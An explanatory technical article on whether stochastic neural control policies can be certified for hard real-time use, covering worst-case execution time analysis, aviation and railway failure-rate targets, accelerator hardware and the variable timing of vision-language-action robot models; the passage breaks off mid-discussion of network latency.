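# Certifying stochastic neural policies for hard real-time control

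## What a hard real-time certificate has to show

A hard real-time controller is a computer that steers a physical system and must deliver each command before a fixed deadline. Autopilots, train protection equipment and brake-by-wire systems in cars contain such controllers. Before an airline or a railway can put one into service, an authority has to certify it, which means finding that the evidence for its safety meets a rule. For decades engineers wrote the control laws by hand, but researchers now also obtain them by training neural networks. *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* describes an F-15 that NASA flew with neural networks in its control system, which compensated for changes in handling such as those caused by structural damage. Some learned controllers pick each command partly at random. Critics argue that no authority could certify such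 a controller, and their argument depends on what a certificate has to show.

### The control loop and its deadline

A flight controller that holds an aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose above or below the horizon) might run at 50 hertz. Every 20 milliseconds it reads the sensors, computes an angle for the elevator (the control surface on the tail) and sends that angle to the actuator that moves it. This 20 ms interval is the loop's period. The simplest deadline is the end of the period, so each command must reach the actuator before the next sensor reading arrives. The controller issues 180,000 commands in an hour of flight, and the deadline applies to all of them.

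Lipari and Palopoli (2015), in *Real-Time scheduling*, describe a recurring task of this kind by its worst-case execution time C, relative deadline D and period T. Each repetition of the task is a job. If job j becomes ready at time aⱼ, the next becomes ready at aⱼ + T, and job j must finish by aⱼ + D. The response time Rⱼ is the time from when job j becomes ready to when it finishes, including any wait while the processor does other work. The task's tardiness is the largest value of max(0, Rⱼ − D) over all jobs, and for a hard real-time task it must be zero. In the pitch controller, D and T are both 20 ms, so a single job with a response time of 23 ms is 3 ms late and breaks the guarantee.

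In the classification that *Real-Time Aware IP-Networking for Resource-Constrained Embedded Devices* (2024) adopts, a deadline is hard if a late result is useless and a miss can be catastrophic, firm if a late result is useless but the system can do without it, and soft if the result loses value gradually with delay. The pitch command has a hard deadline, while a video player that must decode a frame every 25 ms has a soft one, because a late frame only makes the picture flawed. Some authors count firm tasks as soft, and others call them non-critical hard tasks.

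A missed hard deadline need not cause an accident. When a command is late, the actuator typically keeps using the previous one, and Lipari and Palopoli expect a loss of control only if misses come too often or too many in a row. Designers still require every deadline to be met because this lets one engineer verify the timing from a few numbers, without a model of the aircraft, while another designs the control law on the assumption that commands arrive on time. No machine can satisfy this requirement literally. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) gives the example that hitting any computer with a hammer will make it miss its deadline. A timing guarantee for software therefore assumes working hardware, and the safety argument has to include the probability of hardware failure separately.

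C is the hardest of the three numbers to obtain. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a program can take on given hardware, over all inputs and all hardware states, such as the contents of fast memory. In *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues distinguish it from two figures that people often confuse with it, the longest observed time and the proven upper bound. Suppose that the pitch program never takes more than 11 ms in a million test runs, that its true WCET is 13 ms, and that an analysis proves it cannot exceed 16 ms. The observed 11 ms is too low because the tests missed the worst combination of input and hardware state. The 16 ms bound is higher than the true WCET but safe. The true WCET is usually unknown, and only an upper bound can support a guarantee, although Wilhelm and colleagues describe measurement as the common method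 in most parts of industry.

An underestimate can also delay other programs on the same processor. Lipari and Palopoli give the example of three tasks that need 1 unit of time in every 4, 2 in every 5 and 2 in every 6. The total load is 1/4 + 2/5 + 2/6 = 0.983. Since that is no more than 1, a scheduler that always runs the job with the nearest deadline will meet every deadline. If the first task sometimes takes 2 units, the load rises to 1.23 while this lasts, and in their example schedule all three tasks run late.

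Jitter is the cycle-to-cycle variation in the time between a control loop's inputs and its outputs. A pitch controller that responds in 5 ms in one cycle and 17 ms in the next meets both deadlines but has 12 ms of jitter. Jitter matters because engineers often design control laws for a constant delay.

### Certificates, test records and failure rates

A certificate covers every unit built to the design, for its whole service life and in all the conditions in which it may operate, while even a good test record covers only what some units did under conditions the testers chose. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance on the safety rule for airliner systems, allows exhaustive testing as evidence for simple systems. For complex systems, it treats exhaustive testing as impossible or impractical because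 nobody can list all the system's states or run that many tests. Applicants may then rely on development assurance, planned and systematic work to show that the developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

The guidance classifies failure conditions by their effect and sets a permitted frequency for each class. Aviation's design assurance levels (DALs), which grade the rigour of development, follow the same order. *Enabling Scalable Real-Time Certification for AI-Oriented Safety-Critical Systems* (Anderson, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes this ordering for DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software.

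| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
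| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ stands for one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft. It comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British authority certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the design of aircraft systems accounted for a tenth of them. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures together. To avoid adding up every hazard, the authority later assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit. The 10⁻⁹ target therefore applies to each failure condition, while the limit for all catastrophic system failures on an aircraft is 10⁻⁷. The FAA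 also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable, and it describes meeting the numerical targets as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

A DAL specifies how rigorous the development process must be, not a failure rate. Engineers can measure and combine the rates at which mechanical and electronic parts wear out. For design errors, as Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains, the industry has no agreed way to calculate a rate, so it relies on the rigour of the development process instead. The level depends on the function being performed, whatever technology performs it. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel imagine one neural network that reads airport signs in three different products. They assign DAL D if it only reads signs aloud to the pilot, DAL C if it can brake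 the aircraft automatically, and DAL B or A if it guides an aircraft without a pilot.

Railways use safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each level corresponds to a tolerable rate of unsafe failures per hour of operation. According to the train-electronics supplier EKE-Electronics, the range is 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. Here too the calculation includes only random hardware failures, while process requirements deal with design errors. In *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, the retired engineer Roger Short notes that users nevertheless expect the combined rate of failures from both causes to stay within the range. He checked this expectation against experience, estimating that a sample of SIL 4 equipment had run for about 710 million hours without causing an accident. If we pessimistically assume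 one accident, the rate is 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because unsafe failures are more frequent than the accidents they lead to, and almost nobody publishes figures for them.

### Neural policies and stochastic policies

A policy π is the function that turns what a controller observes into a command. In the pitch controller, the observation o might consist of pitch angle, pitch rate and airspeed, and the command u = π(o) is an elevator angle. A neural policy computes π with a trained neural network, which is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's coefficients, called weights, using recorded examples or simulation. Inference means running the trained network once to obtain an output.

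A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution π(u | o) over commands u, given sensor readings o, and draws one command from it. In a common design, the network outputs a mean μ(o) and a standard deviation σ(o), and the controller computes u = μ(o) + σ(o)ε, where ε is drawn each cycle from the standard normal distribution. If the mean is 2 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.3 degrees, an aircraft's elevator might receive a command of 1.8 degrees in one cycle and 2.4 in another, even with identical sensor readings. Many neural policies involve no random draw, and an engineer could add one to a hand-written control law.

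### Four meanings of "determinism"

Critics often sum up their doubts by saying that learned controllers are not deterministic. The vocabulary of real-time engineering is generally loose. *Real-Time* (2019), a website about the field's concepts, describes terms such as "hard" and "predictable" as largely confused even among researchers. "Deterministic" is at least as unclear, since it can refer to any of four properties.

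Bounded time means every command arrives within a known time limit. Anderson and colleagues are referring to this when they write about the "non-deterministic effects" that arise when programs share hardware. Repeatability means the same input and internal state give exactly the same output. Predictable behaviour means engineers can state in advance what the controller will do for whole ranges of inputs, for instance that it never commands more than 5 degrees of elevator at cruising speed. Traceability means each part of the program is linked to a written requirement, and each requirement is linked to code and tests.

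A controller can have one of these properties and lack another. A program that searches for the best command may always return the same answer to the same input but need 40 ms when the input is difficult. A program that adds a random number to a short formula may always finish within 1 ms but hardly ever give the same output twice. A network with fixed weights can finish on time and give repeatable outputs even though its designers can't say what it will command for an observation they haven't tried. Schweiger and colleagues report that the AI-based pilots flown in tests in the early 1990s were deterministic. Assessors still judged them hard to certify because the range of possible inputs was so large and because intermediate development documents and qualified tools were missing.

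### The argument against certification

The case against certifying stochastic neural policies has four premises.

1. A certificate needs a time bound for every command, and a stochastic neural policy has none.
2. A certificate needs test results that carry over to the deployed system, and the results of testing a stochastic neural policy do not carry over.
3. A certificate needs a rate of dangerous failures below the target, and nobody can show such a rate for a policy that draws its commands at random.
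4. A certificate needs behaviour that is traceable to written requirements, and the behaviour of a neural network is traceable only to its training data.

The conclusion is that no authority can certify such a policy. Any one of the premises would be enough, because a certificate needs all four things. Each premise combines a claim about the rules with a claim about the technology, so a defender of learned controllers could dispute either.

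Critics concerned with timing start from requirements like Anderson and colleagues' example, in which a task must issue a cockpit warning within 100 ms of detecting a stall. To verify such a requirement, engineers need to know the programs' worst-case execution times (WCETs). Neural networks, however, tend to run on processors with several cores and an accelerator such as a graphics chip, where programs compete for memory and other shared resources. Traditional avionics certification depends on isolating programs from one another in time, and Anderson and colleagues warn that without some workable form of isolation, certifying AI-based avionics will probably be impractical. Some policies also repeat their computation a varying number of times before settling on a command, which makes their WCETs even harder to determine.

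A controller that passes a test may behave slightly differently on board. The policy samples a new command in every cycle, so an observation that led to a safe command in the laboratory can lead to a different one in flight. Even without random sampling, a different processor may round the arithmetic differently. There are also too many possible inputs to test them all. Schweiger and colleagues cite an assessment that testing alone cannot in practice give as much confidence in complex AI as the objectives of DO-178C give in ordinary software.

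The failure-rate premise rests on how often the pitch controller samples. It draws an elevator angle from a normal distribution 180,000 times an hour, and that distribution assigns some probability to extreme angles. If a single bad draw could crash the aircraft, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would seem to exclude the design, however unlikely that draw is. Even without the ban, the applicant would have to show a failure rate on the order of 10⁻⁹ per hour or less. No feasible test is long enough to show this, and there is no agreed calculation for the errors that training may have left in the network.

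Traceability is the premise that concerns all neural networks, not only stochastic ones. In conventional avionics software, a reviewer can trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves. The contents list in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that DO-178C has separate sections on traceability in development and in verification, and that its required records include trace data. A reviewer cannot trace a single weight in a trained network to a requirement. The rule that the aircraft must not pitch up sharply near a stall exists, if anywhere, in the training examples. Schweiger and colleagues list this use of data in place of requirements written by people as one of the basic incompatibilities, and Dmitriev and colleagues likewise regard several key aspects of machine learning as incompatible with existing design assurance standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence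 in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (2021) examines whether current aerospace standards are compatible with machine learning.

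## The worst-case running time of a fixed neural network

The first premise of the argument against certification, that a stochastic neural policy has no time bound, is weakest for a feed-forward network of fixed size. In such a network, data passes once from the inputs through a set number of layers to the outputs. Many small control policies have this form. A stochastic version also has to generate random numbers, but this need not make its running time uncertain. The Box–Muller formula, for example, turns two uniformly distributed random numbers into a normally distributed one in a fixed number of steps.

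### The same arithmetic for every input

Each unit in a feed-forward network starts from a constant called its bias, adds each of its inputs multiplied by a weight, and applies a simple function such as max(0, x) to the sum. A program for the whole network needs nested loops over the layers, the units in each layer and the inputs to each unit. The designer fixes all three loop counts by choosing the layer sizes. Sensor readings change the values being multiplied but not the number of multiplications.

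A standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers have trained networks to replace its large tables of scores. A typical network takes 5 inputs describing the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, has six hidden layers of 50 units, and outputs a score for each of 5 possible advisories. The first hidden layer needs 5 × 50 = 250 multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition), the other five need 50 × 50 = 2,500 each, and the output layer needs 50 × 5 = 250. The total is 13,000 for every input. Including biases, the network has 13,305 coefficients, which take up 53 kB at 4 bytes each.

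Ordinary control code is often less regular. Nürnberger, Hochstrasser and Holzapfel (2017), in *Execution time analysis and optimisation techniques in the model-based development*, analysed software for fully automatic flight on a 533 MHz processor. Depending on the compiler and its settings, the upper bounds were 6.0 to 19.2 ms, while the longest measured times were 2.9 to 9.4 ms. The bounds were 83% to 133% above the measurements. The true worst case may be longer than the measured times, because the tests included no sensor failures, but some of the gap came from the structure of the code. The program reads at most four of the 396 entries in a lookup table each cycle, but the analysis tool could not determine which four, so the bound allowed for all of them. The code also handled mutually exclusive modes, such as take-off and landing, in separate "if" statements, and the tool counted the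 time for both. Restructuring a module with many such statements reduced the calculated bound by 44%.

A feed-forward network causes neither problem. It has no flight modes, and a simple program reads every weight once per inference, always in the same order. A more complex implementation can lose this regularity, for instance if it skips multiplications by zero. In *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems*, Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) attribute most of the difficulty to such implementation choices rather than to the mathematics of networks. TensorFlow Lite, a popular package for running networks on small devices, cannot be given a formal timing analysis because it needs an operating system and a general-purpose runtime.

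### Static analysis step by step

Static timing analysis derives an upper bound on a program's running time from its code and a model of the hardware, without running it. No method can do this for every program, because it would solve the halting problem, the provably unsolvable task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Wilhelm and colleagues explain that real-time programmers avoid this problem by limiting every loop and recursion in advance. The analysis then has four main steps.

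1. **Control-flow graph.** The tool decodes the compiled program and divides it into basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a branch in the middle. The graph shows which block can follow which. For the ACAS Xu network it is small, with blocks for starting a layer, starting a unit, doing one multiply-add and finishing a unit.

2. **Loop bounds.** The tool computes the range of values that each variable can have at each point. From these ranges it works out how often loops can repeat, which memory addresses the program can use and which paths are impossible. Sometimes an engineer has to supply a limit by hand, as Nürnberger and colleagues did for square roots and table lookups. In code written for one particular network, the limits are constants such as 50.

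3. **Cache and pipeline model.** A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, and a pipeline overlaps the execution of successive instructions. Their state can change the time for a single instruction by several orders of magnitude. The tool therefore works out which data must be in the cache at each point, whatever path the program took to get there. With a 32 kB data cache, like the one in the flight computer above, the ACAS Xu weights would not all fit, so the bound would have to include many slow reads from main memory.

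4. **Longest path.** For each block i, let tᵢ be an upper bound on the time for one execution and xᵢ the number of executions. The tool finds the largest possible value of Σ xᵢtᵢ, given the loop bounds and the rule that the program leaves each block as often as it enters it.

In ordinary code, the last step is a search over many combinations of branches. In the ACAS Xu network, all the counts are known: 13,000 multiply-adds, 305 units and 7 layers after the input. Suppose that a multiply-add takes at most 20 cycles, the remaining work for a unit 60 cycles and the work of starting a layer 100 cycles. The bound is

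13,000 × 20 + 305 × 60 + 7 × 100 = 279,000 cycles,

or 2.79 ms at a clock rate of 100 MHz. That is about a seventh of the pitch controller's 20 ms period.

The third step is the most difficult. On many powerful processors, it isn't safe to assume the slowest outcome at each instruction and add up the results. Wilhelm and colleagues describe a case on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 where finding an instruction in the cache could make the whole program slower. The hit left the processor free to fetch instructions from the wrong side of an upcoming branch, and these displaced useful contents of the cache. On processors with such timing anomalies, the tool has to follow both possibilities whenever it cannot determine whether an access will hit or miss the cache. It also needs an accurate hardware model, and manufacturers generally don't disclose enough detail for anyone to validate one. Comparing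 the bounds with measured times can expose errors in the model but can't rule them out.

### Times for trained networks

Pearce and colleagues applied static analysis to trained networks in 2020. Their tool, Keras2C, converted a network trained with the Keras library into a C program that could run only that network and needed no operating system. They compiled the program for Patmos, a research processor designed to make timing analysis easy. It has a cache that stores whole functions, so delays in fetching instructions occur only when the program calls or returns from a function.

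Pearce and colleagues mainly tested a network that steers a one-tenth-scale racing car and must issue a command every 100 ms. It has 24,320 connections, each needing one multiply-add. On a single 50 MHz core, the proved bound was 82.83 ms with fixed-point arithmetic, which represents fractions as scaled integers. This is a counterexample to the claim that neural policies have no time bound, although the network is small and few products use such a processor. With floating-point arithmetic the bound was 3,235 ms, far beyond the deadline, which they attribute to the difficulty of predicting floating-point timing. On a processor without floating-point circuits, each operation is a software routine with branches that depend on the numbers. Even with fixed-point arithmetic, the bounds for larger networks exceeded 100 ms. For LeNet-5, an image classifier with 60,000 parameters, the bound was 752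 ms.

*ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar tool for avionics, developed by researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and their partners. The tool generates C code that computes the same function as the trained network, and an analyser called OTAWA can then bound the code's running time. De Albuquerque Silva's presentation *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* gives a bound of 29,349,530 cycles for an ACAS Xu network labelled "regular50". It names no processor or clock rate, and the same number of cycles would take 587 ms at 50 MHz but 29 ms at 1 GHz.

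De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) later sped up the group's generated code in *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*. They rewrote convolutional layers, which take the most computation in image networks, as matrix multiplications and split the matrices into blocks that suit the processor's caches and registers. This cut measured running times by 98% on average. Formulas for choosing the block sizes also reduced cache misses by up to 60%, which allows a tighter static bound.

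Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, instead made the networks smaller. They trained policies with two hidden layers of 2 to 32 units each to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a quadrotor, and ran forty of them on a microcontroller with a 128 MHz Arm Cortex-M33 core. Mean inference times ranged from 10 to 259 microseconds, and only the smaller networks stayed below 40. The slowest used an average of 2.6% of a 10 ms control period.

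These results allow a rough comparison for the ACAS Xu network. The largest quadrotor policy has 12 inputs, two layers of 32 units and 4 outputs, so it needs 1,536 multiply-adds. It takes 256 microseconds on average, or about 21 cycles per multiply-add. The table applies this rate and the rates implied by the static bounds to the ACAS Xu network's 13,000 multiply-adds, at a common clock rate of 100 MHz. The OTAWA row assumes that "regular50" has six hidden layers of 50 units.

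| Processor or tool | Kind of figure | Cycles per multiply-add | ACAS Xu network at 100 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patmos, fixed point | Static bound | 170 | 22 ms |
| Patmos, floating point | Static bound | 6,650 | 865 ms |
| OTAWA, C code from ACETONE | Static bound | 2,260 | 293 ms |
| Cortex-M33 | Measured mean | 21 | 2.8 ms |

Only the OTAWA row comes from an analysis of an ACAS Xu network. The other rows are scaled from results for other networks, without accounting for the fact that memory does not speed up with the processor clock. Still, every row has the same number of multiply-adds, and the time varies by a factor of about 300 depending on the arithmetic, the processor and how conservative the analysis is. At 100 MHz, the fixed-point code on Patmos would narrowly miss a 20 ms deadline. It would need about 111 MHz to meet it, with no other work on the processor.

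### Measured times and extreme value theory

Cao and colleagues measured their policies' running times but did not prove bounds on them. They timed each policy 1,000 times, equivalent to ten seconds of control at 100 Hz. The standard deviation stayed below 24 nanoseconds, or fewer than four clock cycles. They call this jitter, but a standard deviation does not limit how far the slowest run can lie from the average. Still, one would expect such small variation from a simple processor running code without data-dependent branches. A static analysis of these policies looks feasible and would provide a guaranteed bound on their running times.

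DO-178C requires developers to address worst-case timing for software at levels A, B and C, but does not prescribe a method. According to Nürnberger and colleagues, the companion document DO-248 advises developers who rely on measurements to support them with an analysis showing that the tests reached the actual worst case. This is easier for a network than for most programs, because when every inference follows the same path, the tests only have to reach the slowest state of the hardware and not also the slowest path.

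The software that runs a network can affect its running time more than the network's size does. Pearce and colleagues ran five networks a million times each on a Raspberry Pi, using both TensorFlow Lite and their own C code. For the racing-car network, TensorFlow Lite was about ten times faster on average (0.096 ms against 0.98 ms) but slower in the worst observed case (2.269 ms against 1.401 ms). For a toy network with 9 connections, TensorFlow Lite's longest run took 15.1 ms, more than 500 times its average.

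Engineers can also measure short pieces of a program and add the longest times along the worst path in the control-flow graph. This covers some combinations that no complete test run included, but Wilhelm and colleagues note that these methods rarely guarantee a true bound.

Probabilistic timing analysis instead estimates how often a program will take longer than any run seen so far. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. Engineers run the program many times and look at the times above a high threshold u. If a fraction q of the runs exceed u, the probability that a run takes longer than x is approximately

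P(X > x) = q · [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Here σ describes the typical size of the excess over u, and ξ describes how slowly the probability falls for very long running times. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes q · e^(−(x − u)/σ).

Suppose that 1% of the pitch program's runs take longer than 10 ms and that σ is 0.1 ms. The program runs 180,000 times an hour, so to keep late commands below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability that any one run is late must be below 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. If ξ is 0, the running time exceeded with this probability is 12.8 ms, well within the 20 ms deadline. If ξ is 0.1, that time is 25.8 ms, which is past the deadline. Ten thousand test runs would yield about 100 running times above the 10 ms threshold, and ξ estimated from these would have a standard error of roughly 0.1. The test runs therefore could not reliably distinguish a program that meets the target from one that misses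 it.

The theory also requires the measured times to behave like independent draws from one distribution. Consecutive runs of a controller violate this to some degree, since they process similar sensor readings and each starts with the cache contents left by the last. Some hardware designers therefore randomise where data goes in the cache. More basically, the tests must represent real operation. If a second program that competes for memory starts only during an emergency descent, no statistical fit to tests of normal flight will reveal the delay it causes. Anderson and colleagues proposed extending probabilistic analysis to chips with several cores and an accelerator, with stricter analysis for more critical tasks. The method is of little use for a tiny network on a microcontroller, because the running time has almost no variation to extrapolate from.

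### Shared memory on multicore chips

The analysis so far concerns one program on one core. On a multicore chip, the cores share the connection to main memory and often a cache, so a program on one core can cause interference by pushing another program's data out of the cache or delaying its memory reads. On a single-core flight computer, the operating system can give each group of programs, or partition, its own slices of time, and engineers can verify each partition separately. But time slices don't isolate partitions that run simultaneously on different cores.

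European guidance on multicore processors is in AMC 20-193, and the FAA's equivalent is AC 20-193. Both succeed CAST-32A, the position paper that Anderson and colleagues cite. Applicants may use multicore processors, but they should identify the interference channels, the shared hardware through which software on one core can delay software on another, and show that they have controlled the effects. If the platform keeps partitions isolated despite the sharing, applicants may determine each program's WCET separately. Otherwise they have to determine it with all the software running in its final configuration. The guidance has no special rule for neural networks, but they tend to use memory heavily, and cores interfere with each other most through memory.

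*Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that spreads a neural network across several cores. The tool assigns each layer to a core before the program runs, and the cores exchange results through shared memory, with flags to show when data is ready. For an image network modelled on GoogLeNet, the OTAWA bound fell by only 8%, from 2.90 × 10¹⁰ cycles on one core to 2.68 × 10¹⁰ on four. Two early layers that the tool could not split accounted for 83% of the single-core bound. In the part of the network with parallel branches, the bound fell by 46%.

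Aït-Aïssa and colleagues did not study interference precisely and instead added a margin to each WCET to account for it. OTAWA has no model of the four-core chip on which they ran the code, so they computed the bounds for a different Arm processor. The measurements on the real chip suggest why a margin is hard to choose. The input layer slowed down sharply when all the cores read from memory at once, and one later layer, which normally took about 500,000 cycles, took far longer in one run out of ten.

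The size of the bound is a separate obstacle, since 29 billion cycles would take 29 seconds at 1 GHz. At the rate measured on the Cortex-M33, a policy with a billion weights would need nearly three minutes for one inference, even if the microcontroller had room to store it. Large policies need hardware that can do many multiplications at once.

### GPUs, FPGAs and statically scheduled accelerators

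A graphics processing unit (GPU) gets its speed by running thousands of threads in parallel. When one group of threads waits for memory, a scheduler built into the chip switches to another. Manufacturers publish only part of the scheduler's rules, so outsiders can't build the hardware model that static analysis requires. In *MultiVic*, Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues (2025) consider GPU timing unpredictable because of this execution model and interference in shared memory. According to Anderson and colleagues, the FAA had approved GPUs for cockpit displays by 2020, but using them for planning and control was still a research goal.

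In measurements, however, a GPU can look very steady. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran the image network MobileNetV2 on both the GPU and the CPU of an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for embedded AI. With no other work running, the mean times were 10.6 ms on the GPU and 14.5 ms on the CPU. When Swami loaded the CPU, memory, wireless links and disk, the GPU mean stayed at 10.6 ms, but the CPU mean rose to 104 ms, past the 100 ms deadline, and one CPU inference in a hundred took longer than 165 ms. The network's outputs remained essentially the same, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the delays.

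The comparison favours the GPU but can't show why, because the two versions also used different software and numerical precision. It also doesn't give an upper bound on running time. On the GPU, 99% of inferences finished within 10.9 ms, but at ten inferences a second the other 1% amounts to 360 an hour, and a hard real-time certificate has to cover all of them. Timing on a GPU can vary more when the network is small. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) combines collision-avoidance networks with lookup tables that correct the networks' errors. On a workstation GPU, one set of networks took 33.2 ± 1.5 microseconds per input and another took 57.3 ± 12.7. Part of that spread may reflect differences between the networks in each set. Cao and colleagues' largest quadrotor policy took several times as long on its microcontroller, but the standard deviation of its running time was about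 0.01% of the mean.

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. If the designer lays out a network directly as a circuit and keeps its weights on the chip, each inference can take exactly the same number of clock cycles. However, such a circuit is harder to develop than software, and a large network will not fit on the chip.

Kirschner and colleagues used an FPGA to build a programmable processor for neural networks. Each core uses only its own local memory. A separate management core moves data between these memories and the large external memory, following a schedule fixed before the program starts. The cores can't interfere with one another because they share no resources. The only remaining source of variation in running time is the external memory, so the schedule has to allow for its slowest response.

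Kirschner and colleagues tested the design by multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices 100 times on versions with 2 to 16 cores. The running time varied very little compared with the median, though the variation grew with the number of cores because smaller blocks of data required more accesses to external memory. The eight-core version took a median of about 729 million cycles, or 7.3 seconds at 100 MHz, for 1.07 billion multiply-adds. This is about 0.7 cycles per multiply-add, compared with 21 on the Cortex-M33. It is still much too slow for a billion-weight policy that must issue commands 50 times a second. They have not yet built the compiler that would schedule a whole network automatically.

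A fixed timetable works only if the flow of data does not depend on the input. Standard feed-forward networks meet this requirement. Networks that skip part of their computation for some inputs need additional assumptions. A policy that iterates or generates tokens until it meets a stopping condition has no complete timetable unless its designers limit the number of repetitions.

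## Policies with variable computing time, and the effect of late commands

A small feed-forward network does the same arithmetic in every cycle, but the computing time of many newer robot policies varies because they repeat part of their computation a varying number of times or run on a distant computer. Most of these policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate" and output commands for a robot's joints. They can have billions of weights, and one inference usually takes several control periods. Designers can cap the repetitions to make a time bound possible, though the bound is often longer than a control period. They can also let the policy run slowly in the background while a small program sends the policy's commands on time.

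### Tokens, refinement steps and early exits

Some VLA models generate their output as tokens, which are small units such as part of a word or one joint position rounded to a fixed scale. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to run once per token. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) estimates the computing time for a two-armed robot with 14 joints when the model plans 50 commands at a time. The model needs 14 × 50 = 700 tokens, which would take 328 ms on an NVIDIA B100, a data-centre GPU. This is slow, but the number of tokens is the same every time.

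Computing time varies when the policy also generates text. Some VLA models first write out their reasoning, such as a list of subtasks, until they generate a token that marks the end. *TacitVLA* (2026) explains that the commands can't be computed until this text is finished, because the part of the network that computes them takes the text as an input. *DualCoT-VLA* (2026) reports that one inference took 76 ms without reasoning and 3,179 ms with it.

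A program can bound this time by counting tokens and stopping the generation at a limit. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) reports the effect of such limits on one small VLA model. Limits of 96 and 120 tokens never cut the reasoning short and gave the same success rate. A limit of 64 tokens cut it short for 6% of inferences, and the robot succeeded in 95% of trials. A limit of 48 tokens cut it short for 28% of inferences, and the robot succeeded in 90% of trials. Each group of tasks had only 20 trials, so five percentage points correspond to one trial in each group. Still, the results suggest that a limit has little effect on success if it is above the length of the longest text the policy normally needs. Developers would also have to test what the robot does when the text is cut off, since this happens in the cases that take longest.

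Asking a model to be brief does not bound its output length. *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a study of language models on small GPUs, found that length instructions in the prompt shortened the output considerably but often lowered accuracy. A model specially trained to respect token budgets fell well short of them, using fewer than 50 tokens of a budget of 256. Other designs avoid the wait for sequential reasoning. DualCoT-VLA processes its reasoning in parallel and takes 83 ms per inference. TacitVLA learns from reasoning text during training, but its commands do not depend on text generated during operation.

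Diffusion and flow-matching policies compute all the commands of a plan together. They start from random numbers and refine them in n steps. In flow matching, a network v estimates the direction in which the numbers should move, and each step updates the planned commands A by

A ← A + (1/n) · v(A, o, τ),

where o is the observation and τ rises from 0 to 1. If n is constant, the program does the same arithmetic every time. The running time becomes variable only if the software chooses n during operation, for example by continuing until the commands stop changing. A maximum for n then restores the bound.

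Reducing n saves time but makes the approximation coarser. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Real-Time VLAs*, cut the number of steps in a VLA model called π0.5 from 10 to 2, and the mean inference time fell from 61.6 to 22.0 ms. These figures imply about 5 ms per step and 12 ms for everything else. They retrained the model so that its first step covers 70% of the path from random numbers to commands and the second covers the rest. They report only a small loss in performance on a real robot folding clothes. In other models, reducing n saves little time. The model described in *GaussVLA* (2026) takes 13 ms, mostly to process images, and its ten steps account for only 0.6 ms of that.

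An anytime algorithm can stop at any moment and still return a usable answer. Flow policies come close to this, because A + (1 − τ)v is an estimate of the finished commands at every step. A controller could use the latest estimate when time runs out. Its developers would then have to verify the robot's behaviour for every possible stopping point, because a busy processor could force the computation to stop at any of them.

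An early-exit network has extra outputs partway through its layers and stops at the first one whose result seems certain enough. This shortens the average computing time, but the WCET is that of the full network plus all the certainty checks. To lower the WCET, designers have to force an exit at a fixed layer, which leaves them with a smaller network that is usually less accurate.

### Inference over a network link

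Many robots send their camera images to a more powerful computer and receive commands in return. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a B100 could return commands from π0, the predecessor of π0.5, in 3.3 ms over fast Ethernet, but in 273 ms over a 4G connection to a distant data centre. These estimates assume a constant delay for each type of network, but real delays vary.

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured this variation with π0.5 on a mobile robot. The neural network's computation on the GPU varied least, taking 96.9 ms with a standard deviation of 0.2 ms. Network communication took 21.2 ± 3.1 ms, even over a wired local connection, and resizing the images on the robot's small computer took 11.2 ± 5.0 ms.

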